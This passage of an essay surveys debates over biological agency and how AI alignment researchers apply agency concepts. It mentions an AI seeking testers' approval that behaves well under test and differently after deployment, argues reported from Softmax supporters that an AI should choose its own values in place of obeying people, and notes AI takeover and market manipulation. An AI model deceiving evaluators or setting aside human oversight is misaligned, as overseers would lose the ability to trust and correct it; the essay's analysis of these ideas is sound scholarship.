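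Ball defends the word "cognitive" by arguing that it can mean just competence with information. Sultan goes further, telling Quanta Magazine that the agency she studies expresses "neither conscious desire nor intentionality". Her statement removes the ambiguity, but Dennett could hardly say the same, because taking the intentional stance means attributing beliefs and desires.

### Where the agents stop

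Dennett's early work explained how a mind could consist of mindless parts. A programmer who wants a computer to understand English divides the job among imaginary clerks, such as one who remembers and one who evaluates. Each clerk's job is then split among less clever clerks, until the last ones only have to pick the larger of two numbers and a machine can replace them. The explanation works because the clerks need less intelligence at every step. If there is cognition all the way down, it seems that no clerk is ever simple enough for a machine to replace.

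*The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) describes how Dennett revised this picture. At first he treated the neuron as the bottom level. By 2017, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he had decided that neurons were more "enterprising and idiosyncratic" than his obedient clerks, so he moved the bottom level inside them, to motor proteins and similar parts, which he called "motiveless automata".

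So despite the essay's title, Dennett did not believe in cognition all the way down. "In the end, we want to get to mechanism," he told Challenger in 2023, and he described talk of what a system knows as a way of getting a preliminary picture of it. He was less clear about where cognition stops. In 2017 he called some proteins automata, but the 2020 essay calls some enzymes, which are other proteins, smart. Either view stops the regress, which only requires that the parts keep getting simpler and that the series ends somewhere.

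Gessell and De Brigard raise a different worry that is harder to answer. Psychologists divide memory into functions such as encoding and retrieval. If a neuron is an agent, it has its own goals, such as getting energy, repairing itself and predicting the signals it will receive. If a network of neurons turned out to be predicting some property that appears nowhere in the psychologists' account of memory, both descriptions could be correct without either helping to explain the other.

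The same could happen with cells and bodies. A cell's goals concern its own chemistry, and regulating acidity and salt does not add up to building a head. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, accept that biochemical, biophysical and bioelectrical events implement whatever groups of cells achieve. In the worm, one can trace this in outline from the voltage pattern in the tissue to the voltage of each cell and then to the proteins in its membrane. But the explanation never requires the cell to want anything, so closing the gap between the levels makes the cell's own agency look less necessary.

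### What else would count

If using information to keep oneself going is enough for agency, there are a great many agents. But according to Schaetzle and Hendlin (2021), in *Between Teleophilia and Teleophobia*, the physiologist Denis Noble finds agency only in "organisms and groups of organisms", which excludes the cells in a body. Levin disagrees with Noble about these cells, yet he cited Noble to Challenger as the authority for his view that no level of a living thing has a privileged role in causing what happens. Noble's two positions are compatible, because a heart and its cells can affect each other without either being an agent.

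Ball, who defends agency, notes that natural selection acts on the whole animal, so a circuit in its brain acts in some sense "for" the whole. This is a reason to attribute agency to the organism and not to its parts. But it is not always clear what counts as the whole organism. *Dictyostelium* amoebas live alone until their food runs out, and then thousands of them gather into a single crawling body. It would be odd if each amoeba stopped being an agent when it joined the others.

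In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims responds to the philosopher Fred Adams, who argued in 2018 that cognition requires states with conceptual content, such as beliefs, and that bacteria and plants merely respond to stimuli. Sims agrees that cognition requires intentionality, meaning that a state is about something, but he thinks intentionality comes in degrees. He measures it by how far into the future a state can be directed and guide behaviour, which resembles the time axis of Levin's light cone.

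At the low end, an organism detects one condition and prepares for another that regularly follows it. Some wild yeasts, for example, prefer glucose but can also live on galactose. When glucose begins to fall, they start building the machinery to use galactose, up to 3.8 hours before the glucose runs out. This uses energy while glucose is still available, so the yeasts also seem to meet Watson's condition of accepting a loss now for a gain later.

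Sims's test excludes a moon that slows down as it approaches the farthest point of its orbit, because the moon has no internal balance to maintain and has learned nothing. It also excludes a robot that swims away from heat, because the robot could keep itself at the right temperature while its battery ran flat, whereas in a living cell the failure of one part threatens the rest.

The test may also exclude Levin's best examples. The yeast prepares for something that hasn't happened yet, but the tadpole corrects a face that is already wrong, and the worm regrows a head it has already lost. Sims says that not everything an organism does is cognition, even if every organism has some. His continuum therefore supports the essay's claim about single cells better than its claim about tissues.

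DiFrisco and Gawne reject the idea that agency comes in degrees. Birds evolved flight gradually, they point out, but it would be silly to say that their wingless ancestors could fly to a lesser degree. Ball replies that limiting agency to conscious deliberation is just a choice of definition. Sims has a stronger answer, because yeast scores above zero on his scale. But a shared scale doesn't guarantee a shared ability, since we can measure how far a thrown stone travels through the air, just as we can for a swallow, even though the stone can't fly.

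Levin would probably object to Sims's exclusion of robots. In his Noema essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he complains that many people who set life apart from machines never say whether they mean twentieth-century machines, today's machines or anything engineers might ever build. Sims partly anticipates this objection. He doesn't rule out every possible robot, but he suspects that a robot would need something like a metabolism to qualify.

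### Biologists in 2026

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine found no agreed definition of agency and no consensus on whether biology needs one. The philosopher Samir Okasha said that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond in different ways, which biologists have always recognised. DiFrisco still considers the claim that organisms devise their own goals untestable, unless they can report what is on their minds. Sultan replied that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood her, and that the hypothesis that agency is widespread can be tested. Kevin Mitchell believes that every living organism can be a cause in its own right, but he distrusts definitions that sort things into agents and non-agents.

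Nearly all of this argument is about whole organisms. People who defend agency in an animal or a bacterium don't have to attribute it to a tissue, and some are wary of doing so. Ball himself credits Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter with "cogent arguments" against overreach in discussions of development, Levin's field.

Mitchell and Potter want a proper theory of agency, which does not yet exist. It would have to explain how organisms set their goals, whether anything in their molecules or neurons represents those goals, and how they combine information into a decision. Potter thinks the best way forward is to find measurable indicators of different aspects of agency. Candidates include Sims's time horizon and Chis-Ciure and Levin's K.

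## How alignment researchers use the idea

Biologists can study cells for years without settling what an agent is, but the question is more pressing for AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend and respect what people value. Any program can go wrong, but an agent with the wrong goal may find new ways to reach it when people try to stop it. Levin calls this ability intelligence. So these researchers want to know whether an AI has goals, what those goals are, and whether the system is one agent or several.

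Some alignment researchers draw on Dennett but not Levin. Others build on Levin's biology, and Levin now writes about alignment himself.

### Predicting an AI

In the Alignment Forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) draws on Dennett but not Levin. He or she urges researchers to stop arguing about whether future AI systems will "be agents" and to ask instead how well the intentional stance predicts a given system's behavior compared with other available methods.

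Suppose a language model acts like an agent when given a certain prompt, and treating it as an agent predicts this behaviour better than anyone can from its training or internal circuits. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the model with that prompt then really is an agent. If researchers later understand the circuits well enough to make better predictions, calling it an agent becomes an optional shortcut. Whether the model is an agent therefore depends partly on what the observer knows, although how well the intentional stance works for that observer is an objective matter, as Dennett held.

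The post also notes that the stance is harder to apply to an AI than to a person. We can safely start by assuming that people want food, comfort and survival. An AI might want almost anything, and without knowing what it wants, we can't easily tell which beliefs it would bother to form.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, mostly agreed, but argued in a comment on jbkjr's post that the stance can't support the case for AI risk. That case depends on an AI doing something new and disastrous once deployed. The stance may have predicted the AI's behaviour well so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction, and Shah saw no reason to assume it would predict well in one that does. He wanted further evidence, such as how the system works inside or what kinds of behaviour its training favours. jbkjr replied that we can require a goal-based description to hold in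 new situations too, but conceded that this takes extra assumptions about the system's workings, and Shah accepted that.

The objection matters in practice because an AI that wants to help its users and one that wants high marks from its testers could behave identically in every test and differently afterwards. Levin's team had a similar problem with the treated flatworms that looked normal, and needed a voltage dye to distinguish them from untreated worms.

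### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, nearly all at Google DeepMind, go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), arguing that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a point of view. They too cite Dennett but not Levin. They start from a standard definition of agency with four conditions and argue that an observer has to make a choice about each. Most of these choices are easy to see in a thermostat.

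- **Boundary.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings, but we could draw the line around a thermostat in several places. With a learning program, we could include the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- **Source of action.** An agent must cause its own actions. Whether it seems to do so can depend on which variables the observer puts into a causal model.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always gives an output of 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that. There is even a goal that fits every possible system: if it values all outcomes at zero, nothing it does is a mistake.
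- **Adaptation.** A thermostat responds to the cold, so its output changes. But it always follows the same rule, so we could also say that it never changes.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They suggest that Dennett's approach could become a way to choose, by picking the frame that predicts or explains the most, and a choice made that way wouldn't be arbitrary. But they don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame, or rules for converting between one frame and another, as physicists have for the speed of a train.

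Even so, Levin and Dennett's argument shows how two teams could disagree about an AI without either being wrong. One team might be examining the language model alone, while the other examines the model together with the software that lets it act.

### Agents made of agents

The choice of boundary matters even more when a system's parts might also be agents. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with Anthropic's AI model Claude, argues that alignment lacks a mathematical theory of such systems. Kulveit and Levin both use the term "scale-free" for the kind of theory they want, but Kulveit draws on Dennett's stances and doesn't mention Levin.

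Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a superagent from a mere group of agents. In practice, he asks whether it is useful to take the intentional stance towards the group as well as its members. It usually is for a corporation, but probably isn't for a crowd in a shopping centre.

Kulveit wants the theory to represent the superagent and its subagents as the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The objects must have something like beliefs and goals, and the theory must describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the superagent gains agency while its members lose it. He sees some promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes nearly everything a mind does in terms of beliefs.

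Kulveit hopes for a theory like game theory, which gave mathematical form to ideas about conflict previously scattered across military strategy and board games. It could apply within a single AI, where one part may track helpfulness and another harmlessness. If such an AI helped prepare its own training data, these parts could affect what it became. People have conflicting desires too, and some suppress theirs in what Kulveit calls an "internal dictatorship". He would like the theory to be precise enough to define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents.

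A reviewer of Kulveit's post, probably the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, offered a very simple model of when a group counts as one agent. In this model, a choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice, with no ties.

Imagine two players who can each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. Both choose to flip. To see whether the first player has intent, suppose she wants the two results to match but believes the other player will anticipate her:

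| Her choice | What she expects from the other player | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Coin | Either | ½ |

Flipping the coin is her single best choice, so she has intent. The second player also has intent if he wants the results to differ and believes she will anticipate him.

We can also treat the pair as one agent. If both players flip, the four possible results (two heads, two tails, or one of each in either order) are equally likely, so the value of flipping is the average of their values. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the pair could always do at least as well by choosing its favourite result. No preferences make flipping the single best choice, so the pair has no intent. If both players had chosen heads, the pair would have passed the test, because it might prefer two heads to every other result.

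The model meets Kulveit's main requirement because the same test applies to one player and to the pair. It also shows that two agents don't automatically form a third agent. But the result depends on letting each player believe that the other can anticipate her. Without that belief, flipping would be worth the average of heads and tails, so it could never beat both. The pair fails the test because nobody outside it is trying to anticipate it. If a third player were trying to guess their results, the pair could also have a reason to flip.

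The test is also too easy to pass. A door stuck shut would have intent if we listed "open" among its options, because we could say it prefers to be shut. Dennett excluded his lectern because the stance told us nothing new about it, but the model has no such rule. The reviewer calls the model "extremely simplistic" and says that a real theory would first need a better account of single agents.

In 2025 Richard Ngo, who had mentored jbkjr's work on the intentional stance, proposed a related idea called coalitional agency, in which an agent is a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals. He suggested that such a coalition needs to make decisions in ways that give its members no reason to misrepresent what they want.

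### Alignment modelled on bodies

Softmax, a San Francisco start-up, wants to build superagents. Its founders include Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch, and it lists Levin among its collaborators. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, doesn't mention Levin or Dennett, but its main example is one of Levin's: liver and muscle cells do different things from day to day, yet they share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy.

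Softmax calls this "organic alignment" and contrasts it with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and the company argues that this becomes more likely as the AI grows smarter than whoever gives the orders. Its researchers therefore train groups of simple agents in game-like worlds. They hope that small groups will learn to act as larger agents, that these will form larger groups, and that the process will eventually include people.

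In the comments on *alignment first intelligence later*, a post about this approach, one reader warned that organically aligned AIs might come to see humans as parasites instead of useful parts of the whole. The reader added that human societies also align organically, and have produced Stalin and Mao. Someone defending Softmax's view told another commenter that no written specification of goodness would hold up in situations as new as those a superintelligence would create. The defender argued that an obedient AI would be no safer, because it would carry out people's mistakes, and that the only safe outcome is that "the model has agency and chooses to care about us".

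That describes the result Softmax wants but doesn't explain why the AI would choose it. Softmax says organic alignment arises among individuals who depend on one another. People may depend on advanced AIs for a long time, but it is much less clear that the AIs will keep needing people.

The biology is not very reassuring either. Human fingers are separate because the cells between them die before birth. Those cells aren't parasites, but the body is healthier without them. A whole can do well while disposing of its parts, which is why Kulveit's question about kindness matters.

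Shear has compared failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. He says a group of agents would need something like an immune system, and that an AI trying to take over everything has already become cancerous. But this defense might fail, because one very capable AI could overpower the others.

### The noisy neighbours

In *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) try to define misalignment using Levin's biology, and they thank Shear for his comments. They begin with the economic idea of an externality, a harm that one person imposes on another without agreement. For example, Alice's loud parties keep her neighbour Bob awake.

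Suppose the parties are worth $10 to Alice, and the lost sleep costs Bob $20. Bob can pay her $15 to stop. Alice gains $15 and gives up something worth $10, while Bob spends $15 to avoid a loss of $20, so each is $5 better off. Now suppose the parties are worth $20 to Alice and the lost sleep costs Bob only $10. Bob won't offer enough to stop her, so he puts up with the noise.

On this reasoning, if both are rational, Bob has chosen what happens in either case and there is no externality. He even "chooses" the orbit of Mars, since he accepts it as part of the best life available to him. Many economists would reply that bargaining is costly, so some deals never happen. Lyons and colleagues answer that this is a cost like any other, so if Bob finds bargaining too expensive, he has still chosen the noise. They conclude that economics can't define an externality because it sets no limit on what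 a person makes choices about.

An agent's cognitive light cone is the extent of the largest goal it can pursue. An externality is then an event that matters to the agent's goals but lies outside its cone. Carbon monoxide, for example, can kill people who have no way of noticing it, and a detector brings it inside their cone. Misalignment occurs when one agent's effects fall outside the cones of the other agents, or of the system they belong to. In Levin's account of cancer, for instance, the tumour's activity escapes the body's control.

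Under this definition, alignment depends on what the affected party can control. Lyons and colleagues say it has nothing to do with how well the agents' values match. They accept that a superior AI might make plans that people cannot predict or regulate. Widening the AI's own cone would not solve that problem and could make it worse.

A wide cone doesn't have to bring concern for others, though these researchers also write as if it did. They say that the cone marks what an agent "functionally cares about", and that as an agent's self grows, harming others becomes like harming itself. But caring in this sense means only trying to control something. A general who plans to conquer a continent has a very wide cone that includes everyone who lives there. Lyons and colleagues mention the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist promise to work for the liberation of all beings, as a way for people to widen their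 cones. A vow to rule all beings would be just as wide, so the concern in the Bodhisattva vow comes from what it promises.

On Levin's account, cells join together because a cell can't tell its neighbour's distress from its own. Lyons and colleagues think prices connect people in a similar way. If your bread goes mouldy and you buy another loaf, you push the price up slightly, and other shoppers buy less even though they don't feel your hunger.

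However, prices reflect only what people can pay for. If sleeping undisturbed is worth $20 to Bob but he has only $5, he can't pay Alice enough to give up parties worth $10 to her. The new definition correctly counts the noise as an externality, because it is beyond Bob's control. But in a market he would still lose sleep, and people who owned little would have the same problem in an economy run mostly by AIs.

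Lyons and colleagues hope to use markets for alignment. They propose an "alignment compiler", in which AIs' trades would reveal how people can get the AIs to behave as people want. They expect honest answers because traders who bet on false beliefs lose money. This works less well if a trader can change the outcome it is betting on, as a powerful AI might.

### Goals nobody put there

In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin points out that human societies don't agree on what a good life is, so anyone who aligns an AI has to choose some values and state them openly. This is hard to reconcile with his paper with Lyons and Pio-Lopez, which treats alignment mainly as an engineering problem rather than a question of which values are right.

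Levin's more radical claim is that even simple systems have goals that nobody put there. He cites his laboratory's work on living constructs and on sorting algorithms, which computers use to put lists in order. He thinks engineers build things that let minds "ingress", or enter, the physical world from a largely unexplored space of possibilities, rather than making the minds themselves. If so, a system's real mind would be found in what it does despite its design. A language model's words might then give a false impression of an inner observer while a quite different mind in the same system went unnoticed.

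Levin's new view differs greatly from what he wrote with Dennett, when they credited natural selection with the cell's abilities and saw nothing mystical in purpose. For Dennett, a chess computer that "wants" to win is just running its program, and the wanting is a useful way to describe what the program does. Levin now thinks the computer's mind does not lie in anything the program makes it do. He also rejects the physicalist idea, which Dennett shared, that building a body or machine creates whatever mind it has.

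Levin had already said that evolution never selected for the behaviour of his frog-skin constructs. But a goal that selection didn't supply could still have a physical source. Many alignment researchers already accept something like Levin's claim about selection, because they worry that training gives AIs goals nobody intended. They can look for the source of those goals in the training data, the rewards and the network itself. To support the claim that a goal came from outside the physical world, Levin would need one that remained unexplained after a full account of a system's parts and history.

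Levin acknowledges that whether this space of possibilities exists is highly controversial. His lab is studying how a system's own motivations relate to the goals its builders tried to give it. He is encouraged that the first major new ability his team found in Anthrobots, tiny constructs made from human airway cells, was a kind of healing. But he says there is no guarantee that other new abilities will be benign, especially in systems less like living things.
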